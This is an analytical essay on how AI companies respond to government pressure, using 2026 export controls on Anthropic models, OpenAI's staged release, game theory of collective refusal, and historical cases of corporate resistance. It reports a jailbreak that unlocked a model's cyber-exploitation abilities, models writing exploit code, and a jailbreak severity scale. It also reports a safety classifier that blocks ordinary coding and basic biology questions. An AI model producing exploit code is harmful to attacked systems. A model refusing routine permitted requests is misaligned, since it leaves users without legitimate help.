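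The technical disagreement matters more. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to open up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, but Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's first public account, on 12 June, mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code, which made the finding sound somewhat less serious than it was.

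Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything officials published, and the government later accepted a fairly small technical fix. Both facts suggest that the jailbreak was less serious than officials claimed. The officials may still have acted in good faith, since they had about a day to judge a report about a model that even Anthropic considers unusually dangerous without safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

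### What Anthropic agreed to

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials, in person or online, almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

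His public announcement on X contained no conditions. He wrote that nobody needed a licence for the models any longer, and that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" is odd because the governing executive order ruled out licensing.

The conditions were in his letter to the company. Reuters saw it, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

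- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity

Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic's announcement matches this list and goes further. The company promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with competitors towards a voluntary industry standard. The announcement did not mention Lutnick's right to bring the controls back.

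It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 now hands those requests to an older model. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining of restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

The settlement's written terms included little that Anthropic opposed. It had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years and wanted common rules for everyone. A developer that disliked such testing would have found the same terms much harder to accept. Anthropic conceded more on how the government had acted. Lutnick had shown that he could take a leading product off the market with one letter, and the settlement left that power intact.

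### Why Anthropic didn't sue this time

A lawsuit is supposed to replace the official's judgment with a court's. To bring one, a company needs a good legal claim, money for lawyers and enough revenue to survive until the ruling.

Anthropic seems to have had a reasonable legal claim against the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified several weak points in it. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was still pending in Congress. The military-intelligence rule it invoked is tied to particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that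 the department had exceeded its powers.

Speed only partly explains why Anthropic stayed out of court. In March it had won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after filing, about as long as the June negotiations took. But the D.C. Circuit had refused similar relief, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Suing would also have put officials on the defensive just as they were looking for a way out. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public too, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility, or the risk of the government switching the models off again, could interfere with the sale.

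The settlement was good for Anthropic but less good for others. In a letter of 3 August, five senators complained that the two sides had negotiated out of public view, and warned that customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could vanish without notice (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how a company could rebut or appeal such an order, and what legal authority lets officials request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls. A court ruling might have answered some of these questions for every developer.

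### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

Next, two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, its newest family of models. Quartz (2026) reported that only 20 partners would get access at first. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI still complied, and The Information reported that Altman told staff this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

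He was probably right. OpenAI released the models to the public 13 days later, on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He approved of government testing, provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

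Officials may have had good security reasons for the request, but OpenAI also had an obvious reason to accept it, having just watched its rival lose a product overnight. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler made the connection explicit, answering that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That is very close to a standing threat against the whole industry, and it has force because the government made an example of Anthropic.

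### A common scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute also led to joint work that bears directly on a common response. There was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so Amazon, Anthropic and the government could look at the same report and reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

In July, Anthropic published an early version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It scores a jailbreak on four factors: how much capability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The total puts the jailbreak in one of five bands, from informational to critical. If the attacker gains no added capability, the score is zero regardless of the other factors.

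That last rule favours Anthropic's side of the argument. If Anthropic's tests were right and weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report would score zero. The rule is still sensible, because blocking something doesn't protect people if anyone can get it elsewhere.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. If developers adopt it, they will have a shared procedure for answering claims that their models are unsafe. But no official has to follow it, so a company could score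 a jailbreak at zero and still receive a letter like Lutnick's.

### Refusing in public, with rivals' support

If a company refuses, the government has to carry out its threat, drop it or get what it wants another way. The company has to be able to survive the threat being carried out. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because most of its revenue came from elsewhere.

Apple was in a stronger position when it refused to help the FBI in 2016. Investigators had a locked iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. On 16 February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. In an open letter published the same day, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, argued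 that such software could unlock many other phones and that the government could use the same power to demand surveillance tools.

Cook had money, loyal customers and the legal option of asking the judge to cancel the order before Apple obeyed it. But the Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone, while 38% thought it should not. Public sympathy helps, but a company with other strengths can manage without majority support.

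Apple's competitors supported it in their own names. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and other companies filed one amicus brief, and Twitter, LinkedIn, eBay and others filed another. This was much more than any frontier developer did for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But the situations differed. A ruling against Apple would have applied to every company that makes secure products. No competitor could win business by unlocking Apple's phone for the FBI, so Google and Microsoft could help a rival without giving anything up.

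The day before the hearing in March, the Justice Department announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. Other companies learned that Apple could refuse without being harmed, but they didn't get a binding precedent because no court had settled the question.

### When the law forbids speaking

A company can publicize a threat to make it politically damaging for the government and to warn other companies. To do so, it needs a story that outsiders can understand and that it is legally free to tell. Publicity can also backfire, as it did when the Pentagon held Anthropic's publicity against the company.

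A threatened company may be legally barred from going public, as Apple was in Britain in 2025. In January the Home Office secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to be able to hand over data unencrypted. The Act forbids a company to disclose that it has received one. The Washington Post revealed in February that the order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple can't read them.

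On 21 February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, and said existing users there would have to turn it off later. It repeated that it had never built a backdoor and never would. This was a partial exit, in which Apple gave up one feature in one country to avoid weakening it everywhere. The withdrawal still helped the British authorities, because Apple can read ordinary backups and hand them over in response to a warrant.

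Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the Home Office's attempt to keep the existence of the case secret. WhatsApp, which competes with Apple in messaging, applied to submit evidence supporting Apple. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which could have exposed Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September that covered only British users' backups.

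Apple's most effective ally was the US government, which could bargain with Britain as an equal. An American AI developer has no such ally when the US government is the one threatening it. Several European politicians were alarmed when Fable 5 disappeared in June, but they mostly concluded that Europe should build its own models.

### Leaving the market

A company can also leave. Threatening to leave helps only if the government values what it would lose, but leaving protects the company's principles even if the government doesn't care. Either way, the company needs enough business elsewhere.

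In 2010, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine, google.cn, which it had filtered since 2006. China required every search engine to censor, so this was a general rule and not a threat aimed at Google. On 12 January 2010, Google disclosed that hackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. It said it would stop filtering results and discuss with the authorities whether it could legally run an unfiltered service, and it recognised that it might have to close google.cn.

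The authorities did not give way. On 22 March Google began redirecting Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which the mainland's filters could still block. When officials objected and Google's operating licence was due for renewal, the company replaced the redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site. The authorities renewed the licence in July, and Google kept some staff and its advertising business in the country.

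Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about 36% at the end of 2009 to about 20% a year later, according to the research firm Analysys International. Baidu, the local leader, gained most of what Google lost. Microsoft continued to run a censored version of Bing in China. The government lost very little, because a willing replacement already had most of the market. By 2018, Google was working on a censored search app for China, known as Dragonfly, which it abandoned after protests from staff and politicians.

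A US frontier developer would find it far harder to leave its home market, where it has most of its staff, data centres and investors. It can realistically stop selling to a particular agency, as Anthropic offered to do before the Pentagon designated it. A joint threat by several companies to leave a country differs from a threat by one company alone.

| Option | What it requires | What it costs | Effect on rivals |
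|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | A demand the company can live with | The disputed limit or product, and probably more demands later | Officials can point to the concession when they approach the next company |
| Comply with safeguards | Control over the product after delivery, and a tolerant customer | Engineering work, blocked legitimate requests, doubts about enforcement | They may get the same terms, but a rival still holding out loses bargaining power |
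| Negotiate privately | Something the government wants, and time | Concessions that outsiders can't check | They don't know the real terms and may face the same demands |
| Refuse | Other revenue, and the ability to survive punishment | Lost contracts, possible exclusion from further markets | They can take the lost work, or learn that refusal is survivable |
| Speak publicly | Legal freedom to disclose, and a clear story | Angrier officials | They get a warning and can decide whether to help |
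| Sue | A good legal claim, money, and time to wait for a ruling | Legal fees, uncertainty, a worse relationship with officials | A win can protect them all, and a loss can bind them all |
| Leave the market | Enough business elsewhere | Customers and market share, often for good | Those who stay gain the customers |

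## Why does each company's best choice depend on its rivals?

A company that is alone in refusing a government takes the whole punishment, and its competitors can pick up the work it loses. If they all refuse, the government may have no other supplier. So each developer has to guess what the others will do, while they try to guess the same about it. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can help work out how confident a company must be that its rivals will also refuse before refusing makes sense, and how a government can undermine that confidence.

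### Two companies and one threat

Suppose a government makes the same demand of two companies, A and B, and both dislike it. Each can refuse ("hold") or accept ("yield") without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative and combine money with everything else a company cares about, including its red lines.

| | B holds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 8 for each | −10 for A, 6 for B |
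| A yields | 6 for A, −10 for B | 0 for each |

If both companies refuse the government's demand, the government drops it, and each company keeps its limits and its customers. If only one refuses, the government punishes it and gives its work to the other, which gains business but has to accept a use it dislikes. If both yield, both lose the limit and neither gains business from the other.

Each company does better by holding if the other holds (8 rather than 6) and by yielding if the other yields (0 rather than −10). This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not otherwise. It has two stable outcomes, both companies holding and both yielding. Both companies prefer to hold together, but if each expects the other to yield, neither gains by holding alone.

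Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold. If A holds, it can expect 8p − 10(1 − p). If A yields, it can expect 6p. Holding is at least as good when

8p − 10(1 − p) ≥ 6p, which simplifies to p ≥ 5/6.

So A needs to be about 83% sure that B will refuse before it refuses too. A company that sincerely wants to refuse, but thinks its rival is only 80% likely to do the same, should still yield. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from its yielding that it never cared about the limit.

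The threshold is high mainly because a company that holds alone loses so much. If the government doubles that loss to 20, A has to be 91% sure. The February dispute had a similar imbalance, since Anthropic stood to lose far more from the full set of punishments than its Pentagon contract was worth.

### More companies make it harder

With three companies, A has to trust two others. Suppose each of them holds with probability q, independently of the other, and the front breaks if either yields. The chance that both hold is q², so A needs q² ≥ 5/6, and q must be at least about 0.91. The Pentagon was dealing with four developers in February. By the same reasoning, each would have needed to be at least about 94% confident that each of the other three would hold.

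Even that would not ensure that every company holds out. If three companies are each 91% likely to hold out, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will yield.

These figures are probably too pessimistic in one respect. Competing developers follow the same news and get similar legal advice, so their decisions are not really independent. If they tend to hold out or give in together, each needs less confidence that any particular rival will hold out.

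A common front may also survive one defector. Suppose A succeeds by holding out as long as two of the other three companies do too. With the same payoffs, the confidence A needs in each of them falls from 94%, when all three must hold out, to about 74%. Whether xAI's early signature ruled out a common front therefore depended on how well its model, Grok, could replace Claude. If Grok was a poor substitute, the Pentagon still needed OpenAI or Google.

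### How a government can divide them

Now suppose the government improves its offer, so that a company that yields alone gets 9 instead of 6. If B holds, A gets 9 by yielding and 8 by holding. If B yields, A gets 0 by yielding and −10 by holding. A should therefore yield whatever it expects B to do, and B should do the same. Both companies then get 0, although each would get 8 if both held. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

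Because both companies yield, the government doesn't have to pay the extra reward for yielding alone. If one company does hold out, the reward may still cost the government nothing extra, because it can offer that company's cancelled contract to the rival.

Divide and conquer means winning a group's compliance by approaching its members separately, so that each fears being the last to yield. Economists worked out much of the theory by studying monopolies. A monopolist can ask its customers to sign contracts promising never to buy from a new competitor. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives the example of 100 customers and a competitor that needs 15 of them to operate efficiently. Once 86 have signed, the competitor stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, since there will be nobody else to buy from. The monopolist may therefore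 get all 100 signatures without paying for them, even though every customer would be better off if they all refused.

If the monopolist approaches customers one at a time, it can pay the early ones to sign and then show their signatures to the rest, who may sign without payment. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in 2000 and showed how much the monopolist gains from offering different customers different terms. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the corrections in a reply and stressed that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions.

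A government buying AI is in a stronger position than that monopolist because a military that wants one capable model may need only one signature, while the monopolist needed 86 out of 100.

*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested the theory in an experiment. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. Communication instead led the seller to make divide-and-conquer offers when it could give buyers different terms. This suggests that OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer every AI company the same terms may have been more useful than it first appears. Equal terms would have removed special rewards for yielding, although the Pentagon could still have punished companies that refused.

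Political rulers use the same method. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) tries to explain how dictators such as Mobutu Sese Seko in the Congo stayed in power for decades with almost no supporters. In its model, two groups of producers can remove the ruler if they act together. But when one group proposes this, the ruler can offer, before the other group answers, to tax the group that spoke up and share the money with the other if it stays loyal. The first group foresees this and keeps quiet, so the ruler never has to pay the bribe, and outsiders see a country with no opposition. Silence among AI companies is similarly weak evidence that they agree with a government's demand.

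Acemoglu and his co-authors meant their model for countries with weak institutions, where little constrains the ruler. American officials face more constraints, since courts overturned several of the measures against Anthropic and Congress can take powers away from the executive. But the model requires only that the ruler can answer any challenge with a private offer and can treat the groups differently. Ordinary procurement lets officials do much of both, because an agency can lawfully negotiate with each supplier alone and choose the one it likes.

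### Knowing where the others stand

In the assurance game, companies may yield simply because they misjudge each other. Suppose A and B have each privately decided to hold if the other does. If neither knows the other's decision, both yield. If B tells A, A still doesn't know whether B expects A to hold, and B will hold only if it does. A can help by privately replying that it will hold too, but it can't be sure that B believed the reply.

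The companies need common knowledge, meaning something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies exist largely to create it, because people at a ceremony can see that everyone else is getting the same message. CASBS, a Stanford research centre, describes an experiment in which a researcher named Arias used a radio-style soap opera about violence against women. People who heard it at home on a CD player did not significantly change their attitudes, but those who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did. A joint public statement by several chief executives would work like the loudspeaker, while a series of private phone calls would be more like the CDs.

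Google and OpenAI staff relied on this idea in an open letter, quoted by Reece, when they claimed that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". That is true if yielding alone is worth 6, but not if it is worth 9, because then a company can gain by yielding even when it is certain its rival will hold.

The events of February are hard to explain by companies' ignorance of each other's positions alone. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, so OpenAI knew Anthropic's position when it signed a day later. In a two-company assurance game, OpenAI should also have refused. Perhaps the contract was worth more to OpenAI than a joint refusal. Perhaps it thought xAI had already made a joint refusal impossible, in which case more openness between the companies would only have confirmed this. Or, since OpenAI said its safeguards protected similar limits better, it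 may not have thought it was yielding.

### Dealing with the same government again

Rivals who expect to face more threats together have another reason to hold. Suppose the reward for yielding alone is 9 and the same threat keeps returning. A company that yields now gets 9 once and then nothing, because its rival will never trust it again. A company that keeps holding gets 8 every time. Holding is better if the company values each round more than a ninth as much as the one before.

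Resistance is harder than it looks because the government can remember who resisted. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, described the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ, and argued that officials respect limits on their power only when that is in their own interest. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned his theory into a laboratory game. A leader takes 6 units from one player, destroying 3 of them, and can give 1 of the other 3 to a second player to buy support. The leader fails only if both players pay to challenge him.

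Repeated play reduced the exploitation, but leaders still tried it at least half the time. They also punished favoured players who took the victim's side. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader mostly kept exploiting someone, only the favoured player resisted at the start. The leader made that player the next victim in eight of those nine games.

When the experimenters hid which player had resisted, the rate of joint resistance in later rounds rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Anonymity may be one reason companies found it easier to support Anthropic through trade associations. An official can see that an association filed a brief, but not which member pushed for it.

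Private messages helped too, and the favoured player's message mattered most. When both players signalled that they would resist, they successfully resisted together 48% to 70% of the time, depending on the version of the game. When the favoured player gave no such signal, they did so at most 4% of the time, even if the victim promised to resist. A later experiment in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that replacing more restricted messages with free conversation raised successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%.

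Most of the players were students with tens of dollars at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence of what AI companies would do. The pattern may still apply to companies. Cason and Mui also ran a version in which groups made every decision, as companies do, and the groups resisted about as often as individuals did.

If so, the most useful promise comes from the company that would gain most by yielding. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines on how the technology is used, but Anthropic needed to know whether OpenAI would take the contract.

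### Sharing losses and limiting rewards

Companies can also change the payoffs. Suppose a common fund pays enough of a punished company's legal bills and lost revenue to cut the loss from holding alone from 10 to 4. The condition becomes

8p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 6p, or p ≥ 2/3.

Each company now needs to be 67% sure that the other will refuse, instead of 83%. A court that quickly suspends the punishment has much the same effect, as Judge Lin's injunction did for Anthropic. A developer facing a similar threat today would probably expect to lose less by refusing alone than Anthropic expected in February.

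But insurance doesn't help once yielding alone is worth more than a successful joint refusal. If the reward for yielding alone is 9, even a fully insured company that is certain its rival will refuse does better by yielding. The companies would then have to reduce the reward, which is the purpose of a pledge not to replace a rival that refuses. If a pledge brought the reward down to 2, they would be back in an assurance game, and joint refusal would be easier to achieve than in the original game.

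| Reward for yielding alone | Payoff from holding alone | Confidence needed to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −10 | 83% |
| 6 | −20 | 91% |
| 6 | −4 | 67% |
| 9 | −10 or −4 | No level is enough |
| 2 | −10 | 63% |
| 2 | −4 | 40% |

A pledge reduces the reward only if companies are penalized for breaking it. Normally a company would ask a court to enforce a rival's promise, but here the courts are part of the state that the companies are trying to restrain. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes this as a general difficulty for powerful groups, which need to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline their own defectors.

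### How medieval merchants restrained rulers

Medieval merchants had to solve this problem without a friendly court. A ruler who wanted foreign trade would promise visiting merchants safety. Once they were coming regularly, he could gain by robbing a few of them or neglecting to protect them. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds made such promises believable. Greif developed the argument in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

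When trade is small, the prospect of losing a robbed merchant's future tolls deters a ruler from cheating. In the model, the total value of trade rises with the number of merchants until it reaches a peak, where one more merchant adds nothing. If the ruler cheats a few merchants at that point and they never return, trade hardly shrinks. He saves the cost of protecting them and loses almost no future income, so their boycott doesn't deter him however patient he is. Even if each victim persuades ten friends to leave as well, the ruler still loses very little.

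A joint embargo costs him all his tolls. Let τ be the toll on each unit of trade, c the cost of protecting it, and δ the weight he gives to next year's income relative to this year's. He keeps his promise if

c ≤ (τ − c) × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is what he saves by cheating, and the right side is the present value of the profit he would lose in all later years. If the toll is 10 and protection costs 4, for example, he saves 4 once and then loses 6 every year after. He will not cheat as long as next year's income matters to him at least 40% as much as this year's.

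A ruler can undermine an embargo by treating well the merchants who still come. Trade is scarce during an embargo, so these merchants are unusually valuable to him, and they have good reason to believe he will treat them well. Some merchants will therefore break an embargo that relies on goodwill, perhaps enough of them to make it useless. Greif and his co-authors concluded that a guild had to punish members who broke an embargo. Guilds could do so because they controlled valuable privileges at home. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a guild's ban could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others, or ship his cloth with theirs.

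In 1280 the German merchants left Bruges over repeated mistreatment, along with most of the other foreign traders, and returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Their local office, the Kontor, had no power over merchants in the German towns, so Bruges had little reason to fear it.

In 1284, after Norwegians pillaged a German ship, a group of German towns stopped selling food and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of all their foreign trading posts. Norway suffered a famine and made amends. By 1307 the Germans could embargo Bruges without merchants from other nations joining them, and the city honoured the agreements that followed.

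When the Hansa, the league of German towns, imposed another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to undermine it by making separate offers of trading privileges to Kampen, which was outside the league, and Cologne, which belonged to it. Kampen accepted, but Cologne, which risked permanent exclusion from the league, refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

AI developers differ from these merchants in two ways. First, each developer matters much more to its customer than one merchant among thousands did to Bruges. Anthropic's refusal hurt the Pentagon, which had no other model in its classified systems. That advantage shrinks as competing models become interchangeable. Second, developers have almost no way to punish each other. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a member for breaking a pledge, that company would keep its customers, staff and data centres.

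Economists disagree about how necessary the punishments were. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the model and found that guilds had to restrict their membership but did not need to enforce embargoes internally. If they are right, AI developers have better prospects of acting together, since very few companies can build frontier models. *Social Capital and Collusion* notes that several well-known claims about the benefits of merchant guilds rest on this one model, so the history is less independent evidence for the theory than it may seem.

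Rulers often encouraged foreign merchants to organise, even when the merchants could not force them to. According to Greif, merchants could trust a ruler's promises if they were able to punish him for breaking them, so more of them came to trade. The Pentagon might also gain if its suppliers organised, because suppliers who fear being punished next, as the contractors' associations did, will be reluctant to build much around government work.

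### When a common front has little power

The 8 in the first table assumes that the government gives up when both companies refuse. But it could turn to a third supplier, train its own model, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If the payoff from refusing together falls below the 6 that a company gets by yielding alone, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma again, even if the government offers nothing extra. Their leverage from refusing together depends on how much better their models are than the best alternative, and lasts only as long as that gap does.

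The state can also compel developers to comply. German merchants could move their business from Bruges to Aardenburg, but an American developer can't easily move its data centres out of reach of the Defense Production Act. If that law allows the government to order a developer to supply a model without restrictions, the government can send the same order to every developer at once, and refusing together would expose them all to punishment.

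Withholding a product puts pressure on a government only if the government wants that product. The Pentagon wanted Claude in February, but in June the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. If Anthropic's rivals had withdrawn their models in sympathy, officials worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks might have welcomed it. A boycott gives companies no leverage against that kind of order, but they can still help each other with evidence, lawyers and publicity.

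Companies also want different things. A developer with no objection to autonomous weapons gains little from jointly defending Anthropic's limits, and it may be glad to see a competitor weakened. Just Security acknowledged that replacing Anthropic would bring a rival large, stable contracts and political goodwill. If one important company would yield no matter what the others did, the others can't rationally be 94% sure that it will hold out.

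Companies that disagree about whether a model should help aim weapons might still both object when a government punishes a supplier far beyond the contract in dispute. OpenAI, for example, signed the contract but agreed with Anthropic in opposing the designation. The guild model supports this narrower aim better than it supports shared red lines, because Greif and his co-authors were explaining how merchants got rulers to respect their agreed rights. They treated the level of the toll as a separate question.

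The payoffs would be the same if A and B were in the wrong, for example if they were jointly refusing to let a government test dangerous models, and sharing losses would help them hold out just as well. Once its members were safe, the Hansa used its discipline to win privileges and crush competing groups of traders, including some that may have been more efficient.

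## What happened when oil and internet companies faced governments together?

In January 1971, fifteen oil companies promised to replace each other's oil if Libya punished any of them for resisting its demands. Their agreement helped one company hold out for a year and a half, but Libya then took its oilfield. In two later disputes, over social media in Turkey and encrypted messaging in Britain, rival companies resisted at the same time but did not share any losses.

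### Libya puts pressure on Occidental first

By 1969 Libya supplied about a quarter of Western Europe's oil. The oil was low in sulphur, and tankers could deliver it without using the Suez Canal, which the 1967 war had closed. Seven large companies, known as the majors, dominated the world oil trade: Exxon, Mobil, Texaco, Standard Oil of California (SoCal), Gulf, Shell and BP. They pumped most of their oil in the Persian Gulf. In *Libyan Ultimatum*, a chapter of his history of the majors, Sampson writes that smaller companies, the independents, produced at least half of Libya's oil and that their rapid expansion alarmed the majors.

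Muammar Qadhafi and his fellow officers seized power in Libya in September 1969. Their government soon demanded back payments and an increase of 40 cents a barrel in the posted price, the reference price on which companies paid tax. It had a reasonable case. Many oil experts thought the companies were underpaying Libya, and James Akins, the US State Department's oil specialist, told several major oil companies that the demands were fair. Exxon would not agree to an increase of more than five cents.

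Libyan officials negotiated with each company separately and pressed Occidental Petroleum, an independent, hardest. In May and June 1970 they ordered it to cut production from 680,000 to 500,000 barrels a day, officially to conserve the field. Occidental had no other crude oil for its European refineries. Exxon produced even more oil in Libya, but it had plenty elsewhere.

In July Armand Hammer, who ran Occidental, asked Exxon's chief executive, Ken Jamieson, for replacement oil at close to cost, but Jamieson would sell it only at the normal price for outside customers. At that price, Occidental could have kept its refineries running, but it would have lost the profit it made on its own cheap crude, and Exxon would have profited from the dispute. Jamieson also distrusted the independents, and Sampson thinks he was slow to see that Exxon was in danger too.

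Occidental gave way on 4 September. It agreed to pay 30 cents more a barrel, rising by two cents a year for five years, and to accept a tax rate of 58% instead of 50%. A spokesman said the company's profits would not fall because its contracts let it charge customers more (US Senate hearings on multinational corporations, cited in Petrini, 2014, *Public Interest, Private Profits*). The three independents in the Oasis consortium soon made a similar deal. Shell, which also belonged to Oasis, refused to sign, and Libya stopped Shell's share of the consortium's output.

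On 25 September the heads of the major oil companies met officials at the State Department. Shell and BP wanted to hold out, even if they lost their Libyan concessions. They reckoned that the industry could meet 85% to 90% of Europe's needs for at least six months without Libya. But the officials feared that European governments would buy from Libya directly. SoCal and Texaco signed by the end of the month, and Exxon, Mobil and BP followed. Shell was the last to give in, on 16 October, after its board decided that resisting alone was pointless. Shell had wanted to refuse if the others did, as an assurance game predicts.

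Libya would have been hard to resist even if the companies had stayed together. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970) reported that demand for oil had exceeded every forecast, tankers were scarce, and the closure of a Saudi pipeline had further reduced the supply of oil in the Mediterranean. Libya also had enough savings to survive a shutdown.

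### Fifteen companies agree to share their losses

Other producing countries quickly asked for similar terms. In January 1971 Libya made new demands, only months after reaching agreements with the companies. It gave Occidental and Bunker Hunt, a Texan independent, until 16 January to accept. Hammer had already asked Shell's chairman, David Barran, whether the larger companies would help the independents next time, and Barran proposed a meeting to all the companies concerned with Libya.

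Twenty-three companies met in New York on 11 January in the offices of John McCloy, a lawyer who represented all seven majors and most of the big independents. They wrote to tell OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, that they would settle only with all its members at once. Fifteen of them, including the majors and Hunt, also signed the Libyan Producers' Agreement, dated 15 January and valid for three years.

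Mulligan (1977), a federal appeals judge, summarised the terms of the producers' agreement in *Nelson Bunker Hunt et al., Plaintiffs-appellants, v. Mobil Oil Corporation et al*. If the Libyan government cut one company's production, all the other producers would take a proportionate share of the cut. For example, if Libyan output were 1,000 barrels a day and the government cut one company from 200 barrels to 100, sharing the loss would reduce each company's output by 10%. The targeted company would lose 20 barrels a day instead of 100.

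If too little Libyan oil was left to supply existing customers in Europe or the Western Hemisphere, companies with Persian Gulf oil would supply their own at cost, or pay a small sum per barrel instead. In return, according to Sampson, each company promised not to settle with Libya without the others' consent. Hammer had asked Exxon for almost the same help six months earlier.

Competitors who agree to share production and negotiate as a group normally risk an antitrust case, so the Justice Department gave the oil companies a business review letter saying it had no present intention of suing. The department insisted that they include the independents in any joint action, and they had to report to it through McCloy. McCloy stressed that such a letter was not a waiver and called it "pretty left-handed". Richard McLaren, the head of the antitrust division, soon warned him that the companies'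 letter covered only the negotiation described in the message to OPEC. The companies obtained further letters as new crises arose.

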